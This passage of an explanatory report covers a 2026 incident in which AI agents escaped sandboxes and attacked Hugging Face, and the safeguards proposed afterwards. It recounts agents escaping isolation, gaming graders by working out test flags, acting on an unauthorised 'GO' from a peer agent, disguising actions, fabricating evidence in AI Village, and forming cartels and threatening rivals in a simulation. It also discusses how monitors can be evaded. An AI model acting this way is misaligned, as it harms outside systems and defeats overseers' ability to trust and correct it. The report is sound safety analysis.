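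### Isolation and limited permissions

Isolation limits the harm an agent can do, whatever its goal. OpenAI had tested its sandboxes before July, but the agents got out through the software store that the sandboxes relied on. OpenAI rebuilt the store to remove the shared login and block the known route to administrator access, and brought it online early on 6 July. Agents were back on the internet 47 hours later, about a day after the cybersecurity tests had restarted.

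OpenAI now requires untrusted code to run in virtual machines behind two layers of network controls, one around each sandbox and one around the wider group of machines. It is also isolating or replacing the services that sandboxes share. An agent would then have to defeat several controls to get out.

This protection weakens as the number of agents grows. Suppose each layer stops 99 agents out of 100 and the layers fail independently. Only one agent in 10,000 gets through both, but if 20,000 agents try, the chance that at least one succeeds is 86%. That agent could then tell the others how it got through, as happened in July. If the layers share a weakness, success is more likely. OpenAI's August reports describe the new design but give no measurements of how well it works.

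Permissions can also limit what agents do inside a system. Reid and colleagues describe the *confused deputy*, an agent that carries out a forbidden action because another agent, which lacks permission, asked it to. For example, an agent that isn't allowed to make payments could ask one that is. To prevent this, they recommend giving an agent narrower permissions each time it receives a task from another agent, and checking every sensitive action against what the responsible person has authorised. They also recommend that when an agent is shut down, any subagents it has started should shut down too.

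These measures make agents less useful. According to Reid and colleagues, companies mostly limit customer-facing agents to narrow jobs, such as extracting details from documents or answering questions from a handbook. That is sensible for a help desk, but an agent that can only follow a handbook can't do open-ended research.

### Automated reading of chains of thought

A monitor is another AI model that reads an agent's reasoning and actions and raises an alert if something looks wrong. It can read far more than people can, at any hour. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing. The most serious alerts page staff around the clock, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

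OpenAI had not run these monitors on the tests that led to the attack. It later found that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had used the incident to improve how it detects this kind of behaviour, so the result may overstate how well monitoring works on unfamiliar behaviour. An alert also has to lead to action, and the one in June did not stop the test.

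The 30-minute rule addresses that mistake, because uncertainty now leads to a pause. But the rule could be hard to sustain if most alerts are false. Suppose a monitor reads 100,000 runs, of which 50 are dangerous. It catches 45 of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Staff then receive about 1,045 alerts, and only about one in 23 is real. They would have to pause a lot of harmless work or dismiss alerts more quickly and risk missing the next attack.

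OpenAI's other main finding was that attacks on infrastructure fell more than 100-fold when agents ran with its production setup instead of the simpler instructions used for research models. The production instructions encourage agents to stay within bounds, which suggests that plain instructions matter a lot. But the software also differed between the two setups, so the comparison does not show how much each change contributed.

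OpenAI also offers customers an "auto-review" model, which checks actions that need special permission before an agent carries them out. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the July runs that OpenAI tested. Checking an action beforehand works better for fast agents than sending an alert afterwards, but it slows the agent down and covers only the actions that somebody thought to restrict.

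All these findings are retrospective, because OpenAI tested its defences against an attack it already understood. It acknowledges that future incidents may look different.

There is less evidence from everyday use. According to *How we monitor internal coding agents*, OpenAI's monitor caught everything that employees had reported independently, and more. One reader objected that this is a weak test because it doesn't show what happens when an agent deliberately tries to avoid detection. The reply was that a model would first have to plan the attempt, and the monitor should see that plan in the model's chain of thought. This is a fair point about current models, but it relies on the monitor that the agent would be trying to fool. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that METR found several new weaknesses in that monitoring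 in October.

Monitoring also depends on accurate records. Rein writes that current agents are still fairly bad at hiding misbehaviour from people, but recommends treating the systems that record and display agents' actions as critical to security. Wijk and colleagues found disguised actions in some of the July transcripts, but OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the investigators and the monitors had different records.

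Even an accurate record of a model's chain of thought may leave out the reasons that mattered. If a model loses reward during training whenever a monitor gives its reasoning a bad score, it can learn to stop writing the suspicious parts while still acting the same way. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend keeping monitors' scores out of the training reward.

### Rewarding agents for stopping

A monitor catches an agent that is already misbehaving. OpenAI also wants to remove a reason agents misbehave, which is that they usually get no reward for admitting a task is impossible. It is expanding the use of graders that judge how an agent did a task as well as whether it succeeded. These graders reward an agent for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

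The size of the reward for stopping matters, as an example with invented numbers shows. An agent gets 1 for passing and 0.3 for stopping on a task that really is impossible. If the task is possible, an honest attempt succeeds 20% of the time and stopping earns nothing. Let q be the agent's estimate of the probability that the task is impossible. It then expects

- 0.3q from stopping
- 0.2(1 − q) from an honest attempt

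Stopping is better if q is above 0.4. At exactly 0.4 both options are worth 0.12, and at any other value of q the better option is worth more than 0.12. Cheating is therefore never the best choice if it works less than 12% of the time. With no reward for stopping, an agent that is sure its task is impossible would gain by cheating even if cheating worked only once in 1,000 attempts.

This works only if the grader is good at catching cheating. In July the agents could work out the flag for any task, and OpenAI's scorer did not check how they found it. An agent that knew this would have compared a guaranteed score of 1 for cheating with 0.3 for stopping.

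Grading also requires knowing which tasks are impossible. If the grader rewarded an agent whenever it stopped, the agent would give up on any task it had less than a 30% chance of solving. Developers can make some tasks impossible on purpose, but they may not know whether others can be solved. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks cannot be solved in the intended way, yet OpenAI's models had failed to solve only 22%, so they may have solved some in an unintended way.

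OpenAI has described these graders but has not reported how much they help. Vaid's experiments offer some hope, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in every case, even after seeing an accepted cheat. But Anderson warns that adding another AI grader will not solve the problem. As long as bad behaviour leads to high reward, training will favour subtler versions of it, and agents may even learn to work together to hide it from the grader.

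### Whom should an agent obey?

During the July attack, one agent noted that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorisation, and paused. Another agent, which had no authority to give permission, then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent wrote, "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" and continued.

OpenAI is building training environments that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions and to stay within their original task and permissions, even when other agents are persuasive, but it has not reported results. The models could already do this sometimes, but not reliably. In July, some agents refused to join the attack, and one declined to run code on Hugging Face's servers because doing so was off-task and unethical.

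Agents also need facts from each other, so they should not distrust everything other agents tell them. In Anthropic's hidden-profile tests, groups failed partly because agents ignored information that only one of them had. If another agent reports that a server is down and says to restart it, an agent should be able to believe the report without following the instruction. Before restarting the server, it could check whether a person had authorized the other agent to give that instruction.

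Such checks require reliable identities. The agents on the message board began to sign their messages, but a signature only shows who wrote a message, and an agent can sign an order it has no right to give. Reid and colleagues recommend giving every running agent its own lasting identity, linked to a named person who is responsible for it.

### Monitors from a different model family

If an agent and its monitor run on the same model, whatever misleads one may also mislead the other. Anderson argues that the monitor should always be a different model, preferably from a different family, meaning one with a different developer or origin. Developers usually use a different model, but rarely one from a different family.

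The evidence suggests this will help less than one might hope. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Kim and others of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. With four possible answers, and errors that were independent and spread evenly across the three wrong ones, that would happen only a third of the time.

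Monitoring is a different task, but shared errors would weaken it in a similar way. Suppose each of two monitors misses 10% of dangerous runs. If their errors are independent, only 1% of dangerous runs get past both. If the second monitor misses 60% of the runs that the first misses, 6% get past both, so adding the second monitor still helps, but much less.

Mixing models did not prevent a failure in AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and files. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 made up a list of 93 contacts. A Claude agent, asked to look it up, created an empty file with a suitable name, which other agents took as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. By Reid and colleagues' account, better records of who created the file, and from what evidence, might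 have helped more than adding another kind of model.

To use a rival's model as a monitor, a company may have to show that rival its confidential training records. It could instead run a model with downloadable weights on its own machines, but that model might be less capable than the agents it monitors.

### Reputation and recourse

Human societies rely on more than watching everyone. People also behave well because others will remember what they did, and because those they harm can complain or go to court. Anthropic points out that nothing like this restrains agents yet. It thinks developers should train agents in environments with similar social pressures and redesign shared systems for participants that can copy themselves.

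Reputation, like retaliation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, has little effect on an agent that can come back under a new name. Linking each agent to a lasting owner could change this. The owner could still lose customers or have to pay compensation after the agent had gone, so it would have a reason to choose and supervise agents more carefully.

Nobody has shown that such institutions work for large numbers of agents. AI Village banned o3 only after it had spread invented information for months, and the ban applied only there. The July message board also had rules of a kind, including owners, vetoes and holds, but these helped agents coordinate an attack on a company that had no say in the rules. Institutions for agents therefore need to give people outside the group a way to object and to stop what the agents are doing.

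### Teamwork or independence?

These remedies require agents that cooperate when, and only when, people want them to. Anderson, research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, expects different kinds of training to go wrong in different ways. Agents trained as assistants to a coordinating agent may learn to defer to any group, which makes collusion easier. Agents rewarded for their own contributions to a team's result have a reason to claim too much credit and hide their work from each other. Competition may teach agents to exploit others and cling to their goals, which could make them resist correction by people.

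OpenAI's account of what happened in July fits the first danger, since the company believes that training agents to work together taught them to look for partners elsewhere. For competition, Anderson cites the vending-machine simulation, in which Anthropic's Claude models lied, threatened rivals, refused refunds and formed illegal cartels. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to training on business tasks and training to resist hostile agents. When it left both out of Opus 4.8's training, the behaviour disappeared.

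This is better evidence than a single striking transcript because it compares models with and without the training. But Anthropic removed both kinds of training, so either could have caused the difference. The same models threatened rivals and formed cartels with them, so conflict between models does not rule out collusion.

OpenAI does not consider communication between agents a problem in itself. It continues to train and deploy agents that work in teams, and wants them to learn which channels and instructions to trust. Anthropic stresses that autonomy brings benefits but weakens oversight and makes agents less willing to accept correction. It wants agents that can make important decisions alone but will stop and ask a person when the situation is ambiguous. In its view, neither greater intelligence nor good behaviour by individual agents will make groups coordinate well.

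According to Anderson, the Cooperative AI Foundation holds that a group of agents can be unsafe even if each member is safe, so developers need to test and train agents in groups as well as individually. He wants agents to resist bad ideas from their peers without becoming so attached to their own goals that they take extreme action, and writes that researchers are far from knowing how to balance these aims.

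OpenAI's approach seems the most practical of the three, because an agent can work well with others and still check who is entitled to give it orders. But keeping agents on their original task could also cause trouble. Anthropic's three agents fought over one server because each kept to its original task, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face partly because they would not give up on their task. An agent needs to resist persuasion by other agents and still accept a change of plan from the person in charge. Agents will need training and tests that include both situations.

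### Public rules

A company can adopt most of these remedies for its own agents, but it can't impose them on everyone else's. Reid and colleagues, who work at the Gradient Institute, divide deployments into three tiers according to the rules that the agents have in common:

| Who governs the agents | Example | Who can act when something goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation | A company's internal help desk | That organisation |
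| Several organisations under agreed rules | Programmers whose agents work on a shared project | Each organisation for its own agents, and whoever runs the shared system |
| No central authority | Agents that meet on the open internet | Each organisation for itself, and voluntary groups that set common standards |

The July incident moved from the first tier to the third. OpenAI governed every agent on the message board, but Hugging Face had no authority over them and could only defend its own systems. The Australian report, published on 10 August 2026, shows where such gaps are and who might fill them. It makes no policy recommendations and creates no legal duties.

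The report also notes that information about failures is scarce. Public databases mostly record harm that is already known, and companies have little reason to publish mistakes they caught internally. Those mistakes could be the most useful, because they show how a failure begins. OpenAI published one such case in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). When it gave a few staff access to a model built for long tasks, the model failed in new ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests.

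Laws that require companies to report incidents could make such information depend less on companies' goodwill. But The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that carried out most of the July attack. OpenAI used that research model internally and never intended to release it. A rule that applies only to released models would not cover an attack like this one, even though the harm happened outside the company.

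Reports are also of limited use if investigators can't check them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends what incident reports should contain and what information developers should keep and provide to investigators on request. METR wants companies to track incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. METR also wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and study their training data.

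Wijk and colleagues had neither kind of access. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and time with nine of its researchers, but they could not run the main model, and its training was outside the agreed scope. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They could describe what the agents did and the reasons the agents wrote down. But to find out whether an agent would have stopped if its task had been possible, or if no peer had answered, they would have needed to run the model again under those conditions.
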